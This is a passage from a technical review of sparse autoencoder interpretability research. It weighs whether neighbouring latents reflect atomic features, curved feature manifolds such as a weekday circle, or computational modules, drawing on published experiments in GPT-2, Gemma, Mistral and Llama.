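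The tests by Peng and colleagues do not settle which version is true. If a network represented its most common features as separate directions and stored the rest in some other form, SAEs would still share a core of common latents, while their other latents would vary with width, data and starting weights. The strong version would produce the same pattern if the SAEs were too small to recover the rare atoms. However, only the strong version predicts that wider SAEs with suitable sparsity will keep adding stable latents until little of the representation is left unexplained.

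Some of Smith's other arguments are weaker against the atomic theory. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts, and asks whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds. Peng and colleagues need not settle this, because their atoms are the units of the most efficient description, whether or not people find them simple. In a later review of the post, Smith called this kind of atomic model more defensible than one where every direction has a clear human meaning, but remained sceptical of it.

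In the comments on the original post, Smith noted that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a set of "ground truth" features that a sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAE should find, and knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The simulations by Peng and colleagues now provide such evidence for artificial data made of atoms. Their results on embedders are a step towards similar evidence for trained networks, but nearly half the latents still changed when they retrained an SAE with a width of 32,768.

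Smith argues that some of a network's knowledge may be tacit, with no feature representing it. A chess program, for example, may follow the rule for how knights move without having a feature for that rule, because the knowledge is spread across the computation that chooses a move. If so, a dictionary could describe every activation vector perfectly and still omit much of the network's knowledge. Text embedders are a favourable case for the atomic theory in this respect, because their final vector is the output and no later layers process it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the activations between a language model's layers, the source of most evidence for splitting and absorption.

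Smith also cites features that need more than one dimension as evidence against a dictionary of independent directions. But Peng and colleagues argue that atoms with correlated activations can produce the same curved patterns.

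## Are neighbouring latents pieces of one curved feature?

In the atomic theory, every feature has a single direction and a strength. The day of the week is hard to describe this way, because its seven values repeat in a fixed order and Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A network could instead represent the days as points on a circle. A feature like this, whose values form a curve or surface, is called a feature manifold. An SAE can only add up directions, so it would need several latents to cover the circle, and latents for adjacent days could be neighbours.

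### When does a feature need two dimensions?

Two ordinary features also fill a plane, so a two-dimensional cloud of points does not show that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates $a$ and $b$ meet one of two conditions:

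- The coordinates are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that some of its values lie in fewer dimensions and never overlap with the rest. Dog breeds with one direction each would be a mixture, because only one breed is present at a time.

A continuous circle is irreducible. No matter how we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points. But seven isolated points on a circle are reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the points.

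Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

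An irreducible feature should have high mutual information and a low mixture index. The weekday feature in GPT-2 had mutual information of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A perfectly even circle would have a mixture index of about 0.22, so the weekdays are less like a continuous circle than a picture of them suggests. They still score better than typical groups of latents.

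### Covering a circle with straight directions

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers it with $n$ evenly spaced latents. Adjacent latents have a cosine of $\cos(2\pi/n)$. If only one latent can be active at a time, the squared reconstruction error is largest halfway between two adjacent latents, where it equals $\sin^2(\pi/n)$.

If two adjacent latents can be active together, three or more latents can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Extra latents then only reduce the sum of the activations, which averages

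$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

over the circle.

| Latents | Cosine between adjacent latents | Worst error with one active | Average activation sum with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 1.07 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 1.003 |

The same circle can therefore produce very close neighbours or none at all. With one active latent, the SAE benefits from packing latents closely. With two, an SAE with an L1 penalty still benefits from extra latents, but by the seventh, each one adds little. A TopK SAE that can use two active latents for the circle gains nothing from having more than a few latents in total to represent it.

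An ordinary ReLU encoder also affects which solution is practical. Three latents can work if the encoder keeps them all active, with activations that add up to 2. Four latents along $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$ are sparser, because the ReLU switches off those pointing away from the input. The cosines between these four are 0 and −1, so a search for neighbours would miss them even though they all belong to one feature.

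### Finding the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues expected sparsity to favour many similar latents over a few spread-out ones, so they searched for feature manifolds by clustering decoder directions. In the simplest version, they linked every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then reconstructed the activations using only each cluster's latents and plotted the result along its principal components.

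Connecting latents in a chain matters because the two ends of a feature may not be close. In a flat circle of seven latents, Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, but Tuesday and Wednesday link them.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, three clusters formed circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each in the correct order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the shape is closer to a cone. If half of each latent's squared length lay along this shared axis, the latents for adjacent days would have a cosine of 0.81, and those for Monday and Thursday 0.05.

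Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by combining the two indices. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th. They found few other interpretable examples and do not know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them.

### Does the model use the circle?

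To test this, they gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about the same as guessing, even though its SAE contains both circles. So finding a clear circle in a model's SAE does not show that the model can use it for arithmetic.

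For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the starting days formed a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, set everything outside the plane to its average, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with the other day's.

They repeated the intervention in Mistral with the plane found by clustering SAE latents, and measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's. In layer 8, this difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to the activations, so the model preferred the new answer in both cases. When they used these two planes in layer 6, the difference was still −2.32 with the SAE plane, but the two answers scored about equally with the directly fitted one.

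This is good evidence that a group of latents can identify a plane that the network uses. In further tests across the whole plane, including points inside the circle, the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. In layer 30, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards the previous day, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved it towards the next. These results suggest that the model can use positions between the seven days, but they do not show whether each latent within the plane corresponds to a separate feature.

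### Could curved features use up the dictionary?

If an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents to a common circle, it may do so instead of learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then

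$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $L_i$ is the loss when it occurs, and $N$ is the SAE's width. An ordinary one-dimensional feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent, so a wider SAE adds features in order of frequency. A curved feature may keep benefiting from extra latents.

In their model, feature frequencies fall off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation depends on which exponent is larger:

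- If $\beta > \alpha$, the loss on common features falls quickly, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the width.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, common features keep attracting latents, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE twice as wide would find only about 62% more features. One common manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

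Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on two exponents that nobody has measured reliably. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues found a $\beta$ of about 0.05. To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, and found that the frequencies fell off with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their own formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and rule out runaway growth. Latent frequencies also may not match feature frequencies. A more speculative estimate they suggest, based on how language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ at 0.07 to 0.34, which would allow runaway growth at a $\beta$ of 0.05.

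The shape of the features may matter more than these estimates. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs learned something like the four-latent solution, with one latent for each end of each axis.

The encoder's fixed threshold is a likely explanation. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires only on points within 26 degrees of its direction. At a radius of 2, the same latent fires on points up to 63 degrees away, and at a radius of 0.5 it never fires. A TopK encoder can select latents by their relative activations instead of a fixed threshold, so changes in radius would not prevent it from dividing the circle into narrow arcs. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their result may not apply to TopK.

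The cones that Engels and colleagues found vary in radius, and such variation made runaway growth less likely in the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues tested. Gemma Scope SAEs also have few active latents with the extremely high cosine similarities that dense coverage of a simple curve would produce. Michaud and colleagues still leave the question open.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents, no more than the manifold has dimensions, reconstructs every point. In shattering, different latents cover different regions and rarely fire together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents partly overlap and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold. The paper uses "tiling" to mean coverage by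 local latents, which includes both shattering and dilution.

They first tested TopK SAEs on artificial data made of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each SAE had 512 latents for 128 dimensions. Compact capture worked best with about four active latents. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when many more were.

In a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, the layer 19 activations for texts that differed mainly in one variable, such as temperature, age, colour or year, formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the probabilities of the corresponding answers gradually too.

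Bhalla and colleagues then tested five SAE designs by adding latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what earlier latents had left unexplained about the manifold. The fit kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the manifold's dimensions, so they conclude that the SAEs dilute these features. Ordinary SAE activations cannot be negative, so even a good solution may need two latents per dimension, which would be a fairer standard for judging whether an SAE captures a manifold compactly. But many of the latents did respond to limited regions of the manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company where the work was done, describes a latent for cold weather that fires at one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat that fires at the other.

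The latents for years are harder to interpret as local pieces. Some fire on every tenth year and seem to represent the final digit, while others carry information about the decade. Together they trace a helix, but we could also describe them as ordinary features for the parts of a date, and we cannot tell from the shape alone which description is right.

### Finding the other pieces

High decoder cosine is an unreliable way to collect all the latents for a manifold. A compact solution may have no neighbours, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they fire. They record each latent $i$ as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe interacting magnets:

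$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i s_i \Big( h_i + \sum_{j>i} J_{ij}\, s_j \Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after taking the other latents into account. Most couplings should be positive in compact capture and strongly negative in shattering, because in shattering each point activates only the latent for its own region. The method groups latents that are strongly coupled to each other, whether the coupling is positive or negative.

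Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on latents for days, colours and temperature, using three latents for each. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that another does) separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine did not separate them. The test was very small, and its nine latents were chosen for how well they reconstruct the known manifolds. It still shows that latents can belong to the same manifold without being neighbours by decoder cosine.

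Without any labels, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, strong couplings do not guarantee a curved feature. Latents for dog breeds could also exclude one another, and Engels and colleagues would count those as a mixture, so someone still has to check the shape each group forms. Latents that respond to several unrelated things also make the firing patterns harder to separate. Goodfire doubts that regrouping latents after training is the most efficient way to find manifolds.

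Another option is to change the SAE to select whole blocks of directions. Suppose a block contains two perpendicular directions with activations $a$ and $b$, which may be negative, and the penalty is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Every point on a circle of radius 1 then has a penalty of 1, so dividing the circle into smaller pieces doesn't reduce the penalty. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes block-sparse designs for curved visual concepts. A block could also combine features that merely tend to occur together, so its shape would need the same checks as a cluster found after training.

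### Random groups as a control

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for triangles and tetrahedra among latents. The corners might stand for alternatives such as first, second and third person, and a point inside the triangle could then represent the probability the model assigns to each alternative. A search through thousands of latents will sometimes find such shapes by chance, so Levinson tested for this with random groups.

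Levinson grouped the 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B SAE by the low-dimensional subspaces that their decoder directions span, then looked for groups whose reconstructed activations fit one of these shapes. Thirteen groups qualified for detailed testing. Levinson also divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes, and only three of those random groups passed the same geometric screening.

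A group of latents can form a triangle even if each latent covers a different part of it, so Levinson tested whether position in the triangle or tetrahedron predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent. Position did better for five of the thirteen real groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of the three random groups.

The contrast is encouraging but weak. If the five successes had been spread at random over all sixteen groups, the three controls would have had none about 29% of the time. The test also favours the triangle, because it compares position in the triangle, which contains at least two independent numbers, with a single latent. Three latents that fire one at a time could therefore do worse on this test even if the model never represents mixtures. Comparing the position with all the group's latents together would be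 fairer.

Interventions did not clearly separate real groups from random ones. Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the real groups that qualified for this test scored in the same range. The highest score, 0.42, came from a group of six latents related to grammatical person, which had also passed the prediction test near its corners. But the judge could not reliably identify a meaning for one of its three corners.

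### Can ordinary atoms form a circle?

Peng and colleagues reply that correlated activations can produce a manifold even if the underlying atoms point in unrelated directions. In their embedding experiments, small sets of SAE latents recovered manifolds for dates and for colours written as hex codes. The colour latents also responded to colours in ordinary text and images.

Suppose, for example, that a network has seven perpendicular atoms, one for each day of the week. On text about a particular day, that day's atom has an activation of 1, the atoms for the days before and after have activations of 0.5, and the rest are off. The vectors for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.67, while those for Monday and Wednesday have a cosine of 0.17. After we subtract the average, the first two principal components show the weekdays in a circle and contain 81% of the variation. Each atom is still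 a single direction, and no two atoms are neighbours. The activations could follow this pattern just because texts about Monday often mention Sunday or Tuesday, much as the months form a circle in word counts.

The results for dates and colours are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it. If an SAE divided a curved feature into pieces, a small set of latents could also recover its shape. A curved colour feature that the model uses for both text and images could also explain why the colour latents work in both.

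The atomic theory's uniqueness theorem requires atoms to occur in many different combinations and ratios. The seven weekday atoms do not, because the activation of one day largely determines the others. The correlations that turn ordinary atoms into a circle therefore also remove the theorem's guarantee that the atoms are unique.

The two accounts differ in what should happen as an SAE gets wider. If a latent covers a piece of a curved feature, a wider SAE may replace it with latents for smaller pieces, and the cosines between neighbouring pieces should rise towards 1. If the latent is an atom, it should stay the same once the SAE is wide enough and enough latents can be active. The latents for words starting with "a" moved apart as Peng and colleagues increased the width, which fits the atomic account. But letter prefixes are separate categories, so this result is weak evidence about continuous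 variables such as colour. A curved feature could also stop gaining latents once the SAE had a compact solution, so a stable number of latents would not rule out a curved feature.

Comparing different SAEs on the same manifold gives some support to the curved account. Bhalla and colleagues found that the decoder directions of different designs matched poorly, but their activations on a given manifold formed very similar shapes. We would expect this if each SAE divided the same curve differently. However, any SAE that reconstructs the model's activations well must preserve much of their shape, and differences between designs could hide atoms they share.

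A clearer test would change how often each value occurs. Researchers could train two SAEs with the same width and number of active latents on one model's activations for colours, using mostly reds for one SAE and mostly blues for the other. If the latents are pieces of a curved feature, more of them should lie among the common colours, and their directions should differ between the two SAEs. If they are atoms, the latents for colours that are common enough in both training sets should have the same directions in both SAEs.

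## Do groups of neighbouring latents show that the network has modules?

The remaining explanation for why neighbouring latents are close is that they belong to one computational module. For example, a group of latents for programming might work together on code while other parts of the network handle prose. But researchers use "modular" in at least three senses, and each needs different evidence.

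| Sense | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Latents with related meanings lie close together | Decoder directions, and meanings that someone has checked |
| Statistical | Latents that fire together lie close together | Decoder directions, firing records and a suitable baseline |
| Computational | The network computes in parts that interact weakly | Interventions on the running network |

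A network can be modular in how it arranges its directions but not in how it computes, or the reverse. It could place all its directions for code close together and still use the same neurons in the next layer to process code and prose. It could also compute in modules whose latents are perpendicular or belong to different layers, and a search for neighbours within one SAE would miss those modules.

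### Lobes in Gemma 2 2B

Li and colleagues studied modules in the statistical sense. They looked for lobes, which are groups of latents that tend to fire in the same stretches of text and also lie near one another. They took the name from the brain, where neurons with similar functions are often close together.

They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They used up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256. A latent counted as firing if its activation was above 1.

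As in their comparison of nearest neighbours, they measured co-firing within these blocks by the phi coefficient, which is zero when two latents fire independently. They compared phi with four other measures. Two of these are Jaccard similarity, which divides the blocks containing both latents by the blocks containing at least one, and simple matching, which is the share of blocks where the two latents are both on or both off. Some invented pairs show why the choice matters:

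| Pair of latents | Phi | Jaccard | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires in 1% of blocks, both in 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Each fires in 1% of blocks, independently | 0 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Each fires in 50% of blocks, independently | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Jaccard similarity gives related rare latents the same score as unrelated common ones. Simple matching gives any two rare latents a high score, because most blocks contain neither. Only the phi coefficient corrects for how often each latent fires.

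Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which treats the latents as a network joined by weighted links and divides it into groups while breaking as few strong links as possible. The links were based only on co-firing, so the algorithm did not use the decoder directions. The researchers chose the number of groups, so the number of lobes is not a finding about the model.

When the researchers divided the latents into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. They labelled the lobes by recording which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of another 10,000 documents.

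The published lobes are very broad, although Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe them as tight groups for subjects such as Python programming, biomedical vocabulary and French text.

### How well do the lobes match the geometry?

On a t-SNE map of the decoder directions, each lobe occupies its own region. Li and colleagues measured this match in two ways.

First, they clustered the latents again using only the cosine similarities between their decoder directions. They compared the result with the co-firing clusters using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for unrelated clusterings and 1 for identical ones. Second, they trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. They tested it on the 20% of latents they had held back and scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives every lobe equal weight regardless of size.

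Phi matched geometry best on both tests, although all five measures found the lobe for code and mathematics. Li and colleagues found that the mutual information was 954 standard deviations above the values they got after shuffling the labels of the cosine clusters, and that the classifier's result was 74 standard deviations above that of one trained on random directions.

The paper shows the scores only in graphs, and the number of standard deviations above chance is a poor guide to their size. If both methods divided 16,384 latents into two equal halves, shuffling the labels would give scores with a standard deviation of only about 0.00006, so an adjusted mutual information of 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance. The two divisions would agree on about 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, a score of about 0.16 would be equally far above chance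 in standard deviations. If the dictionary had four times as many latents, the same degree of agreement would be four times as many standard deviations above chance.

Both baselines also remove every connection between a latent's direction and when it fires. A large difference from them therefore shows that direction and co-firing are related, but not why. Merged latents, correlated features in the text or a computational module could each produce the same result.

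### A perfect match without a module

Suppose an SAE has a set of latents for code whose decoder directions are

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}g + u_i$$

where $g$ and all the $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length one. The direction $g$ stands for "this text is code", and each $u_i$ stands for something specific, such as a bracket or a loop. For any two of these latents,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{1/4}{1 + 1/4} = 0.2$$

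because $g$ is the only part they share. In 2,304 dimensions, this is about ten times the typical size of a random cosine. The merged latents for dog breeds had the same form, so an SAE could produce these directions by adding a general feature for code to each specific one.

Now add latents for prose with directions $\tfrac{1}{2}h + v_i$, where $h$ and the $v_i$ are perpendicular to everything above. If every document is either all code or all prose, latents co-fire only with others for the same kind of document. Clustering by co-firing and clustering by cosine both separate code from prose perfectly, so the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings is 1. A classifier that compares each direction's components along $g$ and $h$ also gets every latent right.

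Two networks could have exactly these activations and process them differently. In network A, each neuron in the next layer reads either one $u_i$ or one $v_i$, so code and prose use separate neurons. In network B, each neuron reads $u_i + v_i$, so code and prose share neurons. Removing a neuron would affect only one kind of text in network A, but both kinds in network B.

Both networks have the same activations in the layer we are studying, so the SAE, the phi coefficients and the lobes are the same too. We therefore can't tell which network we have from any statistic computed from those activations alone.

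Removing the code latents wouldn't settle the question either, because they are inactive on prose and removing them wouldn't change how either network processes it. An intervention can provide evidence about modules only if it tests the neurons that do the later computation, or uses inputs on which both groups are active.

### What the lobe experiment did not control for

Latents with similar directions almost automatically fire together to some extent. A latent fires when the activation vector has a large enough component along its encoder direction. If two latents have similar encoder directions, the activation vector has similar components along both, so the latents tend to fire on the same inputs even if their directions were chosen at random. A latent's encoder and decoder directions are often similar, and when they are, latents with similar decoder directions also tend to fire together.

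Li and colleagues' baseline does not capture this effect, because it uses random directions to predict lobes computed from when the trained latents fire. A stricter baseline would draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations, use them as latents on the same text, and compute new lobes from when these random latents fire. If the new lobes matched the random directions' geometry nearly as well, the result for the trained SAE would be much less interesting.

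Topic is another obvious confounder. Suppose code makes up 10% of all blocks, and two latents each fire in 20% of the code blocks and nowhere else. Within code, they fire independently. Over the whole collection, each fires in 2% of blocks and both fire in 0.4%, which gives a phi of

$$\frac{0.004 - 0.02^2}{0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.18$$

So a positive phi may only reflect that two latents fire in the same kind of document. Researchers could compute phi separately within each kind of document and check whether neighbours still co-fire more than other pairs. They could also shuffle each latent's firing among blocks of the same kind, which would keep the effect of topic and remove any finer relationship.

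An untrained network would provide a different control, since any structure it shares with a trained one cannot come from learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and then used it to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. They did about as well as chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

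The consistent vectors let an SAE learn a latent for a particular token even if the rest of the network has learned nothing. In random networks, latents usually fired on one or a few distinct tokens in every layer, whereas in trained networks they fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs find only trivial features in trained models.

Their results suggest that an untrained network might have some lobes, though they did not look for them. Latents for brackets and semicolons would co-fire because both are common in code. The attention layers of a random network also mix information from earlier tokens into the current one, so activations on a page of code could share a component that reflects its vocabulary. This component would act like the direction $g$ in the example. It is unclear whether it would be strong enough to produce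 lobes like those in Gemma, but researchers could test this with Li and colleagues' method.

### Linking latents across layers

Evidence about computation must connect latents to what happens later in the network. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tried to do this for concepts in a biology textbook. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layers 20 and 21, and kept only latents that represented recognisable biology concepts. They selected these by comparing activity on the biology textbook with activity on history and geology textbooks.

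They first linked latents that fired in the same sentences, measuring the overlap by Jaccard similarity. On a map of the resulting graph, different regions were active for different chapters, such as those on inheritance and the respiratory system. Sections within the respiratory chapter activated overlapping regions with different centres. Part of this structure comes from the method, because the filter could favour latents concentrated in particular chapters. A textbook also groups related concepts, so co-firing could reproduce its chapters whether or not the network has modules.

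Winnicki and colleagues built a second graph using a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates how one layer's activations lead to the next. A link from one latent to another means that a transcoder latent reads from the first latent's direction and writes to the second's, and that all three are active in the chosen text. These links are closer to computation than co-firing alone, but the main text reports no experiment that removes the first latent and checks whether the second changes. The researchers call the links readable projections of the mechanism. They say the most important next step is to use links based on attribution, which would estimate each latent's effect.

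Graphs of this kind can also offer little beyond token counts. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues clustered GPT-2 latents using graphs of the tokens around their activations and got a purity of 0.760, almost the same as with decoder cosine similarity and lower than with token counts alone.

### Swapping one group for another

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) intervened on groups of latents. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a short prompt such as "The capital city of China is". At each layer, they kept the latents that were among the five most active on any token. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. They treated each connected group of the remaining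 latents as a candidate module.

Some groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as capital city. To test them, the researchers switched off one group and raised the activations of another. For example, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should make the model answer "English" when asked about China's language. They tested ten countries with three facts each, eleven English words with translations into three languages, and eight verbs with five transformations.

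The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer. The last column gives the share expected when swapping both groups if the two kinds of swap succeeded independently of each other.

| Task | Swap the concept | Swap the relation | Swap both | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

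The country results are the best evidence here for modules in the computational sense. Swapping the country hardly interfered with swapping the fact, as we would expect if the two groups interact weakly. There was some interference in translation. Most attempts to change what the model did with a verb failed. Switching to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked when the verb stayed the same, while switching to the first letter worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model may handle these relations with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than a specialised group of latents.

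Changing whole groups worked better than changing only the latent with the largest effect in each group, which gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task. This shows that one latent does not capture everything the model uses, but not that the latents in a group have different functions. The main stream of activations carries information forward from layer to layer, so SAEs at several layers may detect the same "China" feature. A group with one such latent per layer would pass the correlation test, and changing all of them would be more effective than changing one, even if the network had only a single feature for China.

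Deng and colleagues also checked whether removing one task's groups affected accuracy on the others. Accuracy on country facts stayed at 100% when they removed the translation groups, but fell to 73% when they removed the verb groups. Removing the country groups lowered translation accuracy only to 93%. The 100% and 93% results are weaker evidence of modularity than they seem, because many of the removed latents were probably inactive in the other task. The drop to 73% is more informative, since the verb groups must contain latents that the model also needs for country facts.

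The researchers also chose the final groups by hand. For countries, they looked for groups whose removal changed the answer in a predictable way, and for the other tasks they combined several groups. They then tested the groups on differently worded prompts. This is a reasonable check that the groups work outside the prompts that produced them, but the new prompts used the same concepts and relations. When the researchers used transcoders instead of SAEs for the translation task, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time.

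Deng and colleagues grouped latents from different layers by when they fired, without using decoder cosine, so their results don't show whether neighbouring latents in one layer belong to the same module.

### Groups of neurons that pass causal tests

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* takes a more systematic approach, using the network's own neurons instead of SAE latents. In this 2026 paper, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They scored neuron $j$ on each prompt by

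$$a_j = \left| h_j\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's preferred next token. A neuron scores highly only if it is active *and* the prediction is sensitive to it. They linked neurons that were among the top five in their layers on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to find communities of up to 128 neurons.

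They tested each community on new prompts by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. Their measure was KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are unchanged. A community passed on a prompt if, within some set of its layers, it met three conditions:

- Removing the community changed the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Keeping the community and removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers changed it little (at most 0.2).
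- Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, including the community, changed it substantially (at least 0.7). Without this condition, a community could pass the second test in layers that contribute nothing.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On random prompts ending in "an", removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99. Of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only these six, plus four that are active on many kinds of prompt, gave a median of 0.053.

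Communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. A single community passed in at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. Each community had many chances to pass, because every run of consecutive layers within it was tested. As a random baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each one's size and layers, and coverage was about 3%.

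A smaller comparison, on one million prompts, is directly relevant to lobes. Communities built from the score above covered 9.9% of prompts. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave coverage of 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly below the 2.9% for shuffled communities. In this model, strong co-activation was no better than chance for finding neurons that function together. Co-firing might work better for SAE latents, which are sparser than neurons, but a causal test is needed to establish that.

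The communities also differ from Li and colleagues' lobes in that few communities concern a topic. A language model classified the communities that explained at least ten prompts, and labelled 9% of them as concerned with a topic. These accounted for 3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, compared with 31% for common phrases and 15% for grammar. A community for "an", for example, is useful in almost any kind of English text, so it doesn't belong to any one topic. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are approximate.

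A community that passes every test may still not be a self-contained module. The interventions leave attention and all other layers intact, and they apply only at the last token of the prompt. The clustering places each neuron in only one group at a time, although a neuron may take part in several computations. More of the network may also be modular than the low coverage suggests, because the method may miss groups that are rare in its data or that work across several tokens.

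### What would support a claim of modularity?

A direct test would measure how strongly groups interact. Let $E(A)$ be the change in the output when we remove group $A$, and $E(A \cup B)$ the change when we remove both groups. Their interaction is

$$I(A,B) = E(A \cup B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

If the effects add up, the interaction is zero. In a modular network, we would expect interactions to be larger within groups than between them. Small interactions between groups are not enough to show that a network is modular, since every interaction is zero in a purely linear network.

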